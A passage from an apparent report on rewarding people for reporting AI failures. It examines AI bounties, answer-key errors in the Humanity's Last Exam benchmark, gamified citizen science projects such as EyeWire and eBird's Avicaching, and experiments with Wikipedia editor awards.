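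At least one developer includes safety failures in its bounties. Anthropic announced an expansion of its model safety bounty in August 2024, and *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on flaw reporting, cites the announcement.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The largest test of paying for AI failures was an exam, described in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, wanted questions with known answers that the best language models could not solve. They offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. They also offered recognition, since anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper.

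The rewards attracted more than 70,000 attempts from contributors. Software put each question to several leading models and passed on only those the models got wrong to human reviewers. About 13,000 questions reached the reviewers, and the finished public exam has 2,500.

Each submission was in effect a flaw report, since it claimed that the models answered a particular question incorrectly. Software could confirm that the models disagreed with the contributor, but someone still had to determine who was right. The expert reviewers did not have to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes, which is a short time for questions at the level of doctoral research, as many of these were.

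Later checks found many wrong answers in the answer key for Humanity's Last Exam. FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, compared the biology and chemistry questions with published research and judged about 29 percent of the answers incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. In physics, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a close review of 99 questions, which found that 16 had wrong or physically impossible reference answers.

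The physics review also dropped some questions that had more than one defensible answer. One question about metal fatigue required the solver to assume a maximum number of load cycles. The answer key assumed ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice, so a model could reason correctly and still be counted as failing.

The organisers replied that in their own checks, experts disagreed with 15.4 percent of the public answers, and with about 18 percent in biology, chemistry and health. Phan and colleagues say that these rates are in line with other difficult expert benchmarks, and that some questions draw on contributors' hands-on research experience, which a literature search may not confirm. This is a fair objection to FutureHouse's method, but it also means that outsiders have no good way to check those questions.

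In the most thorough audit, *HLE-Verified*, a team at Alibaba (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions with outside experts, AI models and their own reviewers. They accepted 668 as released, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Some revisions corrected only the explanation accompanying an answer, which does not affect scores, and many uncertain questions were outside the reviewers' expertise, so these counts do not show that three-quarters of the exam was wrong.

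### Why selecting for failure selects for mistakes

Careless contributors only partly explain the faulty questions. An exam made of questions that models get wrong will collect faulty ones even if few submissions are faulty, because a model's answer will nearly always differ from a wrong answer key. The model can match the key only by making the same mistake as the contributor.

Let e be the share of submitted questions with a wrong key, and f the chance that the models fail a sound question. If the models fail every faulty question, the share of faulty questions among those that get through the filter is

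e / (e + (1 − e)f)

If 5 percent of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key and the models failed 15 percent of the sound ones, the filter would let through all 3,500 faulty questions and 9,975 sound ones. The 5 percent is invented, but the total of 13,475 is close to the number that actually passed. Faulty questions would then make up 26 percent of the questions reaching reviewers, about five times their share of the submissions. If reviewers caught half of the faulty questions and rejected no sound ones, 15 percent of the remaining questions would still be faulty.

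This problem gets worse as models improve. If models failed only 5 percent of the sound questions, 3,325 sound questions would get through alongside the same 3,500 faulty ones, and more than half of the apparent model failures would be contributors' mistakes.

Zhai and colleagues' results fit this explanation. On questions whose wording or answer they corrected, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 14 percent before the corrections and 52 percent after, compared with 43 percent on the whole corrected exam. Once repaired, these questions were no harder than the rest, so many of them had probably got into the exam because of their faults. AI models helped to identify suspect questions and propose repairs, which could have biased the corrected answers towards those that models tend to give. But human experts made the final decisions, and the 38-point improvement is probably too large for this bias to explain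 fully.

Unpaid volunteers would also make mistakes, and the filter would concentrate those too. But prizes probably add to the problem by attracting more attempts from people who are less sure of their answers. They also give contributors a reason to keep rewording a question until the models get it wrong. Rewording can make a question ambiguous rather than harder, and the software cannot distinguish between the two.

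The same thing can happen wherever people report that an AI gave a wrong answer. The reporter has to know the right answer, and as models improve, a growing share of these reports will be mistaken. The AIID is less exposed, since a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance has failed whatever the reporter believes. The risk is greater for bounties on factual errors, bad medical advice or faulty reasoning, where judges need more than five minutes and at least as much expertise as the reporter.

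Zhai and colleagues found that models tended to be confident in their answers when the question or the answer key was faulty. As a simple check, an organiser could therefore send a report for closer review whenever several models confidently give the same answer and the reporter disagrees. Such agreement would not justify rejecting the report automatically, because models can share a misconception, which is among the most useful kinds of failure to know about.

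### Who takes part and who sets the scope

Critics of bounties object that technical people dominate them and that companies choose what the bounties cover. The winners' backgrounds partly support the first objection. Twitter's winners included a computer science student, a machine learning engineer and an electrical engineer who also researched human rights. Kucenko and colleagues found that winners elsewhere also came mostly from quantitative fields, even though four of the five programmes were open to the public.

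Without data on who entered, though, the results don't show whether non-technical people stayed away or took part and lost. The task may matter more than the entry rules. Humane Intelligence's tree-planting challenge included an essay track, and its winners included people from ecology, sustainable development and economics as well as engineers. The Defense Department required no coding, but a security professional still won.

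In *Bound by the Bounty*, Dennler, Ovalle and colleagues (2023) report on two workshops in 2022 where nine teams criticised and redesigned bias bounties from the perspective of queer people. Three teams mentioned the technical barrier to taking part. Six mentioned risks to participants, such as revealing their sexuality by describing a harm they had experienced, or having to read abusive output to report it.

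In the threshold model, these risks count as a cost of participating, and they fall mainly on the people who know the failures best. With the earlier $500 reward and $50 worth of effort, most people need a 10 percent chance of acceptance to take part. If the risk of exposure raises the perceived cost to $200 for someone, that person needs a 40 percent chance. A bounty can therefore collect many reports about a group but few from its members. Allowing anonymous reports would help, but it is hard to combine with rewards based on public credit.

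The workshops are more useful as a source of arguments than as a measure of opinion. Participants were attending an academic conference on fairness in computing, so they had more technical knowledge than most people affected by AI. Some of the organisers had entered Twitter's bounty and disliked its rubric, and Dennler also co-wrote the survey of bias bounties.

The complaint about scope is harder to answer. Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that monitors automated decisions, called Twitter's cropping tool relatively unimportant and noted that the algorithms behind its timeline and advertising remained closed. The Algorithmic Justice League called the tool a safe choice because its flaws were already public, and noted that the users who first raised the problem received neither payment nor recognition. A company can therefore reward people for finding failures it has already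 admitted while excluding more serious ones.

Some workshop participants went further and asked whether certain systems, such as hiring algorithms, should exist at all, a question that bounties have no category for. Dennler and colleagues conclude that bounties cannot be effective unless the affected communities own them. This is too strong, since the policy researcher at DEF CON got a developer to change its documentation through a programme that the developer's own staff judged. But the developer was willing to make that change, and a bounty gives reporters no power to force changes that a developer doesn't want.

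There is still a good case for bounties. Developers cannot anticipate every failure, as some of the workshop participants acknowledged, and outsiders notice things that insiders no longer notice. A company that cooperates can provide access to its code and permission to test its system, which independent researchers often lack. Companies are already reluctant to offer bounties. Kucenko and colleagues list fears that a bounty will look like an admission of bias, invite demands for larger payments or overwhelm staff with false reports. Requiring every bounty to cover a company's most sensitive systems under outside control would probably make bounties even rarer.

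Attempts to calm those fears can narrow participation. Strict entry requirements would reduce weak reports, but they would also shut out people who have experienced a harm but cannot write code to demonstrate it. Public incident databases avoid the problem of scope. The AIID, for example, accepts reports about any company's system without asking the company. Prizes for such reports could reach failures that no company would pay to hear about, but reporters would lack inside access, and nobody would be obliged to fix what they found.

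## What do points and rankings do to citizen science data?

In citizen science, members of the public collect or classify observations for researchers, usually without pay. As in incident reporting, people choose what to contribute and someone else has to check it. Volunteers who record wildlife or transcribe old weather logs were earning points and ranks before the AIID existed, and some projects have measured the effect on their data.

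### Ranks in Old Weather

In Old Weather, which launched in 2010, volunteers copied weather observations from Royal Navy logbooks dated 1913 to 1923. They picked a ship and could rise from cadet to captain, as Scientific American's *Volunteers Plug Holes in the Climate Record* describes. Each ship had only one captain, and Zooniverse (2013), the platform that hosted the project, said the post would go to whoever classified the most pages on that ship.

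More than 16,000 volunteers produced around 7 million new weather observations from 305 ships in about two years, according to *oldWeather1&2*, a page on the project's history. Philip Brohan, the lead scientist, estimated that a professional would have needed 28 years to transcribe what the volunteers finished in the first six months. These totals don't show how much the ranks helped, because there was no version without ranks to compare them with.

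Eveleigh and colleagues surveyed and interviewed Old Weather volunteers for a 2013 paper, *I want to be a captain! I want to be a captain!*. According to the summary of their findings in *A Game Without Competition is Hardly a Game* (Reeves, West and Simperl, 2018), competition made the work stressful and demotivating when one person built up a lead that nobody else could catch. Contest theory predicts this discouragement, but it is a little surprising here because Old Weather in effect ran 305 small contests, one for each ship. The average ship had about 1,150 pages, and volunteers who disliked their chances on one ship could move to another.

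The effect on accuracy is less clear. Surveys and interviews can show how people felt about the ranks, but not whether those who chased them made more mistakes. The rule for captains counted pages regardless of how carefully they were done. Core contributors interviewed for the University of Sheffield's *Old Weather* valued the work because it was useful, and one liked transcribing in the evening because it felt productive. People who want their work to be useful have a reason to be careful even without a rank, though the contributors interviewed were also the ones who had stayed with the project. *Scientists@Home*, a study of volunteers' motives, found preliminary evidence that what makes people contribute more often does not necessarily improve their work and sometimes makes it worse.

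### Contest days on EyeWire

EyeWire, an online game, provides better data on how much people contribute. Players trace nerve cells through images of a mouse's retina, one small block (a "cube") at a time. The designers began with points and a leaderboard that reset every day, but contributions fell soon after the launch. One designer compared the original game to Mario collecting coins he can't exchange for anything, and the team decided that points meant little without contests.

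Reeves and colleagues studied a year of play, from August 2016 to August 2017, during which EyeWire held 143 contests. Only 494 of the 10,296 active players, or 4.8 percent, took part in any of them. Activity was nonetheless higher on contest days:

| Type of day | Average number of players | Average cubes completed |
|---|---|---|
| No contest | 139 | 3,504 |
| Minor team contest | 153 | 4,429 |
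| Minor marathon | 147 | 6,301 |
| Major team contest | 191 | 5,887 |

Two sides compete for points in a team contest, while everyone in a marathon works together to finish one cell within 24 hours. Minor marathon days had 5 percent more players than ordinary days but 80 percent more cubes, so most of the gain probably came from regular players doing more. The marathons also produced more work than the minor team contests, although their longer time limit may explain part of the difference.

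Players who did not enter the contests also completed more cubes on contest days. They could not win anything, so perhaps the livelier chat or the emails announcing major contests drew them in. The extra activity ended when the contest did. Reeves and colleagues could not measure accuracy because EyeWire has few cubes with a known right answer. The one contest that required accuracy above 80 percent attracted only 13 players on average.

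*Do games attract or sustain engagement in citizen science?* reports more positive findings about retention, based on interviews with eight volunteers, four from EyeWire and four from Foldit, a protein-folding game. Games were not needed to attract them, but the social side and recognition may have helped keep them. All eight were still playing, so the interviews are weak evidence about people who left.

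### The City Nature Challenge

The City Nature Challenge began in 2016 as a friendly contest between Los Angeles and San Francisco, and in 2024 more than 700 cities took part. For four days each spring, people photograph or record as many wild plants, animals and fungi as they can. Most upload their photos and recordings to iNaturalist, a website whose users identify one another's finds. Visitors to the challenge's results page can sort the cities by number of observations, species or participants.

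An observation on iNaturalist becomes "Research Grade" when it has a photo or sound recording, a place and a date, and at least one other user confirms the species. The share of observations that reach this grade is roughly equivalent to a validity rate, but an unconfirmed observation may be correct and just not reviewed yet.

Flister, Tinker-Tsavalas and colleagues (2026), in *The City Nature Challenge as an urban BioBlitz*, analysed two years of the contest in Berlin:

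| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 184 | 361 |
| Observations analysed | 12,179 | 17,852 |
| Research Grade in June 2024 | 54% | 44% |
| Research Grade in December 2025 | 56% | 51% |
| Share from accounts with over 1,000 observations | over 60% | under 40% |

In June 2024, the newer observations had been available for checking for only eight weeks, while the older ones had been available for more than a year. This difference helps explain why quality appeared to fall as the contest grew. By December 2025, the gap in quality had halved. An organiser who measured validity straight after the contest would have mistaken slow checking for bad reporting. Flister and colleagues did not compare these shares with those for ordinary days in Berlin, so we can't tell from these figures whether the contest lowered quality.

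There was no consistent sign that people who submitted more observations did worse work. In 2023, the share of observations that reached Research Grade was highest, at 71 percent, among people who submitted two to five observations, perhaps because beginners photograph common species that are easy to identify. In 2024, it was highest, at 51 percent, among the two accounts with more than 1,000 observations each. However, some of the heaviest contributors were specialists, and an incident leaderboard might attract people with much less expertise.

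In 2023, three accounts supplied over 60 percent of the observations, or roughly 600 per account per day. Several people may share an account, but the contest still depended on a few contributors, much as the AIID depends on Atherton.

These contributors also influenced which species the contest recorded. Flister and colleagues compared the contest's records with 81,270 observations from Berlin between mid-April and mid-May in 2016 to 2022. The share of species that were fungi or lichens was 10 percentage points higher in the 2023 contest and 15 points higher in 2024, while the share that were insects was 14 points lower in 2023. The botanical garden offered a lichen tour in 2023, and a society of fungus enthusiasts took part in both years.

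This is only partly distortion, because the comparison data had biases of their own. The Cornell Lab of Ornithology, which collects bird sightings, supplied 37 percent of the records. In eight days the two contests found 541 species missing from the records of the seven earlier springs, and 264 missing from all the Berlin records since 1938 in the international database that Flister and colleagues used. The fungi made the record more complete but less even, as the AIID's cluster of cases from Kosovo did.

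Most of the extra observations in such a contest are still of species already known. During the 2019 challenge, the Sacramento region's observations increased by 7.8 percent but its species count by only 2 percent, according to UC ANR, the University of California's agriculture and natural resources division. Of the observations identified to species, 57 percent reached Research Grade. The Berlin figures look similar but include observations that nobody had identified to species.

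Researchers may discard even more observations. *A citizen science approach to evaluating US cities for biotic homogenization* used contest data to study whether wildlife is becoming more alike across American cities. It kept only Research Grade observations with precise public locations, which left 2 of the 16 cities with too few to include.

The evidence on whether participants stay is poor. UC ANR reports that more than a third of the 2019 participants had joined iNaturalist in the two weeks before the challenge, so the contest seems to recruit new users. In Berlin, the number of participants fell from 732 in 2019 to 123 in 2022, but the number of observations rose from 3,003 to 4,788. The pandemic came between those years, and nobody knows how many of the 732 kept using iNaturalist outside the contest.

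In 2020 some cities dropped the competition and held a "City Nature Celebration" instead, according to *Teaching an experiential field course via online participatory science projects*. This could have been a useful test of the effect of competition, but pandemic lockdowns changed where people could go at the same time. Students on that course also had to post 20 observations during the event, so some of the contest's observations were required coursework.

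### Rewarding looking instead of finding

eBird, the Cornell Lab's website for bird sightings, has a problem with place. Its records cluster in cities and along major roads, as *Bias Reduction via End-to-End Shift Learning* (2018) shows, because that is where birdwatchers live and travel. An ordinary leaderboard does nothing to correct this. Callaghan, Rowley and colleagues (2019), in *Improving big citizen science data*, point out that many projects rank people by their number of records or species, although another list from a well-covered park may add almost nothing.

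Callaghan and colleagues propose scoring each visit by how much it would improve the researchers' statistical model. For a map of where a species lives, a site far from any earlier visit would score highly. For a study of when birds migrate, the score would depend more on how long ago somebody last visited. Scores would fall after each visit and then slowly recover. They also want to reward people for looking in a particular place, whatever they find there, because rewarding rare finds encourages people to chase rare species and makes the system easier to game.

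eBird had already tried something similar. In March 2015 it started Avicaching in Tompkins and Cortland counties in New York State. Birdwatchers earned points for every checklist they submitted from chosen public places where nobody had recorded birds on eBird before. Each point improved their chances in a lottery for prizes such as binoculars. A lottery suits this purpose better than a prize for first place, since someone far behind the leader still gains from one more visit.

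In *Behavior Identification in Two-stage Games for Incentivizing Citizen Science Exploration*, Xue, Davies and colleagues explain how they set the points. The organiser first chooses how many points each place is worth, and the birdwatchers then decide where to go. To set the points well, the organiser has to predict how the birdwatchers will respond.

Let x be the share of visits that each place received in the past, y the share it receives once there are points, and r the list of points. The prediction is

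y = P(r) x

Each entry in the table P(r) gives the fraction of visits to one place that will move to another when the points are r. The fraction depends on the points, the distance between the places, the number of species a visitor can expect and similar features. Without strong evidence to the contrary, the model predicts that people will go where they usually go. Xue and colleagues estimated the weight of each feature from what participants did in the first weeks.

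The organiser then looks for the points that make visits as even as possible. With n places, perfectly even coverage would give each a share of 1/n, so one measure of unevenness is

D = (1/n) × Σ (yᵢ − 1/n)²

Suppose place A gets 90 percent of visits and place B gets 10 percent, so D is 0.16. If points at B draw away a fifth of A's visits, the shares become 72 and 28 percent, and D falls to about 0.05. If they draw away nine-tenths, B ends up with 91 percent and D rises to about 0.17, slightly worse than at the start. An organiser who offers too many points for neglected places can therefore create a new bias. Xue and colleagues updated the points every week, which gave them a chance to correct such mistakes.

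The predictions were reasonably good. Their error was 0.26, compared with 0.36 for assuming that people would repeat their past visits.

The field results were also good. Between mid-June and mid-September 2015, 482 of the two counties' 2,522 eBird submissions (19.1 percent) came from Avicaching places. Cortland, the neglected county, received 202 submissions, compared with 87 in the two previous summers combined. Unevenness, measured by a scaled version of D, fell from 0.017 in both earlier years to 0.013.

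Xue and colleagues then tested whether the new records helped predict where birds live. They modeled four species using the 2015 data from Cortland, with and without the Avicaching records. Adding the records reduced the prediction error from 0.44 to 0.30 for the ovenbird, from 0.51 to 0.38 for the wood thrush and from 0.48 to 0.41 for the white-throated sparrow. The error for the house finch barely changed, from 0.47 to 0.46. This makes sense because ovenbirds and wood thrushes are woodland birds that few people would record in town, whereas house finches live around buildings.

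The study had no comparison county without points, so some of the change could have had other causes. The models with Avicaching records had more data as well as better-placed data, and the test doesn't separate the two effects. The participants lived near the Cornell Lab, so they were probably unusually willing to help it. Still, the 482 submissions from places that previously had none are hard to explain without the points.

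A later eBird project used the same approach to find out how much roadside birdwatching misrepresents bird life. It gave points at 514 locations on and off the road, up to about 800 metres along trails. The Sonoran Joint Venture, a bird conservation partnership, has also used Avicaching in areas with few birdwatchers, including parts of the Mojave and Colorado deserts, according to its coordinator, Duberstein.

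### Correcting for effort

eBird can also correct some bias after the fact because it records effort as well as birds. On a complete checklist, the observer lists every species detected, along with the time and place. A species missing from the list is then informative, since somebody looked and did not detect it.

If birdwatchers log their hours, researchers can tell a burst of enthusiasm from a real increase in birds. Suppose birdwatchers report a species 50 times in 100 hours at one park and 10 times in 5 hours at another. The first park has five times as many sightings, but its rate is only 0.5 per hour, compared with 2 per hour at the second. If a contest doubled both the hours and the sightings at the first park, its total would rise to 100 while its rate stayed the same.

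This works fairly well in practice. *Incorporating circuit theory into a dynamic model for crowd-sourced observations* (2024) notes that population trends based on complete checklists closely match those from other data. Casual records would also be more useful if observers recorded their effort, according to research reviewed in *Extreme-value modelling of migratory bird arrival dates* (2023). The correction is imperfect because, as eBird warns in its guide for analysts, people differ in skill and the location on a checklist can be a popular hotspot instead of the exact spot. It also can't supply information about places that nobody visited, which is why Callaghan and colleagues want to change where people go.

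### What carries over to AI failures

Reports of AI failures are harder to check than wildlife sightings. Anyone who knows birds can confirm a wood thrush from a photograph years later. A chatbot may give a different answer when someone repeats the question, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. A second reader of an AIID entry can usually confirm only that the article says what the submitter claims. The Berlin contest's reassuring results on quality don't transfer easily to AI failures, because a crowd of strangers could check the contest's evidence directly.

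Checking reports can be part of the game. *The CrowdWater game* describes a game designed to improve the accuracy of volunteers' water-level reports. An AI incident database could similarly give credit for finding duplicates or tracing original documents, which would help its editors review reports instead of adding to their backlog.

Measuring effort is a bigger obstacle, because incident databases do not record the times people used an AI system and nothing went wrong. If reports about a chatbot double, it may have become worse or gained users, or a contest may have led more people to look for its mistakes. Developers' usage logs could help separate the first two explanations, but outsiders seldom see them. Organised tests such as the DEF CON event are an exception, since the organiser can log everything.

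An incident database could still log its searches, including those that find nothing. If Atherton had noted which outlets and months he covered when he searched the Kosovan press, researchers could have compared Kosovo with other countries searched equally thoroughly. These logs would not show how often AI fails per use, but they would help show whether a rise in recorded incidents came from more searching.

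Avicaching also depended on a map that showed the organisers which places were unvisited, and even coverage was a sensible goal. Nobody has a full list of AI systems in use, and giving each one equal attention would be a poor goal when one has a hundred million users and another has fifty. A project could begin with categories it can count, such as countries, languages or industries, before deciding whether to award more points for reports of neglected AI failures.

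Avicaching's participants were also going to watch birds anyway, so the points only had to change where they did it. Few people look for AI failures as a hobby. A birder who sees only three sparrows in an afternoon at an Avicaching site still earns points for a valid checklist, but someone who spends an afternoon testing a benefits agency's chatbot and finds nothing wrong has nothing to submit to the AIID.

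## Do awards make Wikipedia editors contribute more and better?

Awards can make Wikipedia editors contribute more, but there is little evidence that they improve the quality of their contributions. Researchers have given awards to randomly chosen editors and compared them with similar editors who got none, a comparison that most of the citizen science projects lacked. The awards carried no money, and most editors use pseudonyms, so pay and career prospects are unlikely to explain the results.

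### Barnstars for the busiest editors

A barnstar is an informal award that one Wikipedia editor gives another by posting it on that person's page. In *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, Restivo and van de Rijt (2012) took the 1 percent with the most edits among the 144,120 people who had edited the English Wikipedia in the previous 30 days. They excluded anyone who already had a barnstar or administrative powers and drew 200 of the rest at random. They gave barnstars to 100 of them and nothing to the other 100, and followed both groups for 90 days.

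The median recipient made 60 percent more edits than the median editor in the control group, relative to how much each had edited before, and the gap stayed roughly constant over the 90 days. Five recipients stopped editing, compared with 14 people in the control group.

Both groups slowed down, however. The published medians are 2.94 times the editors' output in the 30 days before the experiment for recipients and 2.21 times for the control group. The first is only a third higher than the second, so the medians fit the 60 percent figure only if they include those 30 days. Without those 30 days, the medians are 1.94 and 1.21, so recipients kept up about 65 percent of their earlier monthly pace and the control group about 40 percent. The barnstar slowed a decline among very active editors but did not raise the typical recipient's output above its earlier level.

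Receiving a barnstar also made editors more likely to receive another. Other editors later gave barnstars to 12 of the recipients but to only 2 people in the control group. Those 12 had been no more productive beforehand than the other recipients, so some of the later barnstars probably went to people because they already had one on their page. Public credit can therefore be a poor guide to who is doing the best work.

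### Less active editors

In a follow-up published in 2014, Restivo and van de Rijt gave barnstars to editors at three levels of activity, with 200 people at each level. Only the most active 1 percent did more work after receiving one. Recipients in the two lower groups, the 91st to 95th and 96th to 99th percentiles, showed no clear change in how much they worked and were more likely to stop contributing than people who got nothing.

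The follow-up seems to use the same 200 most active editors as the first paper, since in both papers 19 of the 200 made no edits after the experiment began. Its result for this top group is therefore probably not a replication.

The discouraging effect on the others is puzzling. Restivo and van de Rijt suggest that some people may receive an award at the peak of their activity and ease off afterwards, as if it marked the end of a job. The explanation may also be statistical. Their analysis of when people quit left out everyone who made no edits after the award date, because those people may never have seen the award. If a barnstar prompted a few lapsed editors to come back, make one edit and leave again, they would count as early quitters in the award group, while similar people in the control group would be left out. The award would then appear to drive people away even though it had briefly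 brought some back.

### An edelweiss for newcomers

The largest of these experiments involved new editors. For *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, Gallus (2017) worked with experienced editors of the German-language Wikipedia to create a new award, the "Edelweiss with Star". Each month from September 2012 to July 2013, a script found the roughly 3,000 people who had just made their first edit to an article. Gallus kept those who had contributed at least twice over five days or more. A manual check then removed vandals, advertisers, second accounts, and anyone whose work other editors had entirely deleted.

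About 370 newcomers a month qualified for the award, and 150 of them, drawn at random, received it. Each winner got a message and a picture on their discussion page, and their pseudonyms appeared on a public list in the Swiss section of Wikipedia. The others got nothing and most likely didn't know the award existed. After Gallus removed accounts that Wikipedia later blocked, the comparison covered 1,617 winners and 2,390 people in the control group.

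The table shows the share of each group that made at least one edit of any kind in each period after the award:

| Period after the award | Winners | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| First month | 42% | 35% |
| First quarter | 52% | 47% |
| Second quarter | 34% | 31% |
| Third quarter | 27% | 24% |
| Fourth quarter | 26% | 23% |
| Fifth quarter | 21% | 20% |

The difference was statistically significant for four quarters but not the fifth. The organisers had to give about 14 awards for each additional newcomer active in the following month, and about 33 for each additional newcomer active in the fourth quarter. Each award was only a message and a picture, so it took little effort to give, but the hand-checking took work.

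Some of the first month's activity was people saying thank you. When Gallus excluded edits to the award's page and to people's own pages, the gap in the first month fell from seven percentage points to five. For edits to articles alone, the gap was four points (36 percent against 32).

The later quarters are harder to interpret because a committee gave some winners a second or third award, based on merit, during the first half-year. The lasting difference therefore reflects the effect of the whole scheme, including any encouragement winners got from other editors, rather than the first award alone.

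Winners also did more of the work that keeps the project running. In the first month, 19 percent of them took part in discussions, compared with 13 percent of the control group, and 8 percent edited the pages where Wikipedians write policies and organise the site, compared with 6 percent. For an AI failure database that is short of editors, this kind of work might be more useful than extra submissions.

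Only 94 winners, or 5.8 percent, copied the award to their personal profile page. Gallus treats this as a minimum for how many cared about status, since displaying an award can look vain. Several winners wrote that they were glad someone had noticed their work, and one offered a petal of the edelweiss to the mentor who had helped with a first article.

Those replies depended on a small deception. The award page didn't say that a lottery had picked the winners from the eligible newcomers, and the writer of that first article clearly believed the award was for the article. An organisation that disclosed the lottery might get a weaker response.

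### Why the experiments disagree

Gallus found that an award made newcomers more likely to stay, whereas the 2014 follow-up found that awards were associated with lower retention among all but the busiest editors. Gallus suggests that rewards can motivate even new members if they meaningfully signal appreciation. An official award backed by respected editors may have meant more to recipients than a barnstar from a stranger. The follow-up also studied more established editors. Even its "less active" editors were in the top tenth of all active editors, so they may not have needed a welcome.

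The follow-up's samples may also have been too small. If it split each group of 200 in half, as the original experiment did, chance could easily move a retention rate by seven percentage points, as much as the first-month effect Gallus found. The newcomer result therefore deserves more weight, though it comes from one experiment on one language edition.

Gallus urges caution about it as well, and shows how much depends on what a reader believed beforehand. If π is the probability that a reader gave the hypothesis before the experiment, the probability after a significant result is

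0.99π / (0.99π + 0.05(1 − π))

If the experiment had a 99 percent chance of detecting a real effect and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, a reader who initially thought a real effect 10 percent likely should now think it 69 percent likely, and one who started at 1 percent should now be at 17 percent. These figures are arguably too low, since the first-month difference was far larger than it needed to be to count as significant. A few independent replications would settle the matter much better than any formula, but there do not appear to be any direct ones.

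Wikimedia Foundation staff later ran the largest experiment so far on features meant to help new editors get started, and the results were mostly null (Bayer 2024, *"Newcomer Homepage" feature mostly fails to boost new editors*). Those features were not awards, so the experiment doesn't contradict Gallus, but it does show that new editors are hard to keep.

### More edits or better edits?

None of these experiments measured quality. Restivo and van de Rijt counted edits, and Gallus measured whether people came back. Gallus avoided comparing edit totals because they can be misleading. One person may write an article offline and save it in a single edit, while another fixes 40 typing errors and saves each separately. In its guidelines, Wikipedia asks editors to combine their changes, so an award that made newcomers more conscientious could lower their edit count.

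This problem affects the 60 percent increase from barnstars, because recipients may have done 60 percent more work or may have saved their work in smaller pieces. The award evidently didn't encourage much outright misbehaviour, since Gallus's data show that Wikipedia later blocked about 2 percent of the winners and 3 percent of the control group. But an editor can do mediocre work for years without being blocked.

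The best evidence on quality comes from a study that did not randomly assign awards. *Public Good Superstars* (2025) compares editors' social preferences, such as altruism and concern for their image, with what they contributed to Wikipedia. The data cover 2011 to 2020, according to *Wikipedia editors are quite prosocial* (Bayer, 2024). Editors who cared more about their social image contributed more, and among the most prolific editors this was the only measured motive that still predicted how much they contributed. But image-driven editors, both casual and prolific, also contributed lower-quality content on average. The proposed explanation is that other people on Wikipedia can see the quantity of someone's work more easily than its quality.

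This is a correlation, and people who care about their image may differ in other ways that affect their work. It is still worrying for anyone planning a leaderboard. If rankings appeal most to people who already favour quantity, quality could suffer even without the shift in effort that multitask theory predicts.

### From counting edits to counting reviewed articles

The WikiCup, an annual contest on the English Wikipedia, at first made the mistake of rewarding the quantity of edits. In 2007, its 12 entrants scored mainly for the number of edits they made and the number of different pages they edited, according to Wikipedia's *WikiCup/History*. The 2008 contest had 24 entrants and still relied heavily on edit counts.

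In 2009 the organisers changed the rules before the contest and, to some controversy, again during it. They gave far more points for content that other editors had reviewed than for plain edits, and no points for edits made with automatic tools. By 2010 edits earned no points, and most points came from work such as "featured articles", which have passed Wikipedia's most demanding review, and "good articles", which have passed a lighter one.

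The harder rules did not deter entrants, whose number rose from 60 in 2009 to 120 in 2010. The 2009 entrants produced nearly 40 featured articles and more than 300 good articles. No comparable figures exist for the edit-counting years, and some of those articles would surely have appeared anyway, so we can't tell from these totals how much the rule change achieved. But it removed the simplest way to cheat, because splitting one edit into ten no longer helped.

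Entrants then looked for the easiest points under the new system. "Did you know" items are short facts on Wikipedia's front page, taken from new or recently improved articles. In 2012, each item earned 10 points and a featured article earned 100, according to The Signpost (2012), Wikipedia's community newspaper. That year's winner scored 2,242 points in the final round, including 1,180 from "Did you know" items, which alone would have been enough for fourth place.

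This isn't necessarily bad, since readers may benefit more from dozens of improved short articles than from a few polished long ones. But it means that the relative points for large and small contributions influence what people write. The organisers have repeatedly asked entrants whether the balance is right. The discussion after the 2017 contest, in Wikipedia's *WikiCup/Scoring/Archive 9*, also covered whether adding cash prizes had been worthwhile.

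Entrants could also exploit the timing of rewards. Under the old format, low scorers were eliminated after each round and everyone else's score was reset to zero. In *The WikiCup 2023*, BeanieFan11 (2023), that year's champion, describes being the last person to qualify from both the third and fourth rounds. BeanieFan11 scored 1,064 points in the first four rounds combined and 2,586 in the fifth, partly from 61 good articles.

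From 2025 the top 16 in every round earned points towards the final result, with much more for first place than for sixteenth. BeanieFan11 won again, but had to abandon the plan of barely advancing until the last round, and came third in the first round and first in the other four. The contest's output changed too, as the totals from BeanieFan11 (2025), in *BeanieFan11, WikiCup victor of 2025, covers the results*, indicate:

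| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Good articles | 397 | 689 |
| Featured articles | 60 | almost 50 |
| Featured lists | 15 | 78 |
| Reviews of other people's work | 843 | close to 1,500 |

Good articles rose by 74 percent and beat the previous record by nearly 75, while featured articles fell slightly. One plausible reason is that a steady contest favours work people can finish quickly. Another is that people who would previously have been eliminated could keep competing. The two contests also had different entrants, so the new scoring may explain only part of the increase.

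The number of reviews is perhaps the most useful figure for anyone running an incident database. WikiCup entrants earn points for reviewing as well as writing. In 2023 they completed 545 reviews of good-article candidates and got 397 good articles of their own approved. Candidates that failed also needed reviews, so the contest may have created more reviewing work than it supplied, but entrants did a lot of the extra checking that their own articles required. The totals don't measure how careful the reviews were, and earning points for reviews gives reviewers a reason to hurry.

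### A prize for adding pictures

Wikipedia Pages Wanting Photos is an annual contest in which entrants add pictures to articles that have none. According to the Irish contest page on Wikipedia, the 2021 contest ran through July and August and gave prizes to the three people with the most articles "improved with photos". First prize was a 200-dollar gift card. Other editors criticised some entrants for adding unsuitable images.

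The scoring makes such images easy to explain. A picture of the wrong species is as quick to insert as one of the right species, which may take much longer to find. Judges can in theory use the word "improved" to discount bad pictures, but an image normally appears on the English Wikipedia as soon as somebody saves the edit. Volunteers who never entered the contest may then have to find and remove it. A WikiCup entrant, by contrast, gets no points for a good article until a reviewer has approved it. Without a count of the unsuitable images, nobody can say how common they were, or whether contest entrants did worse than people who add pictures for no reward.

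### Surprise awards and announced rewards

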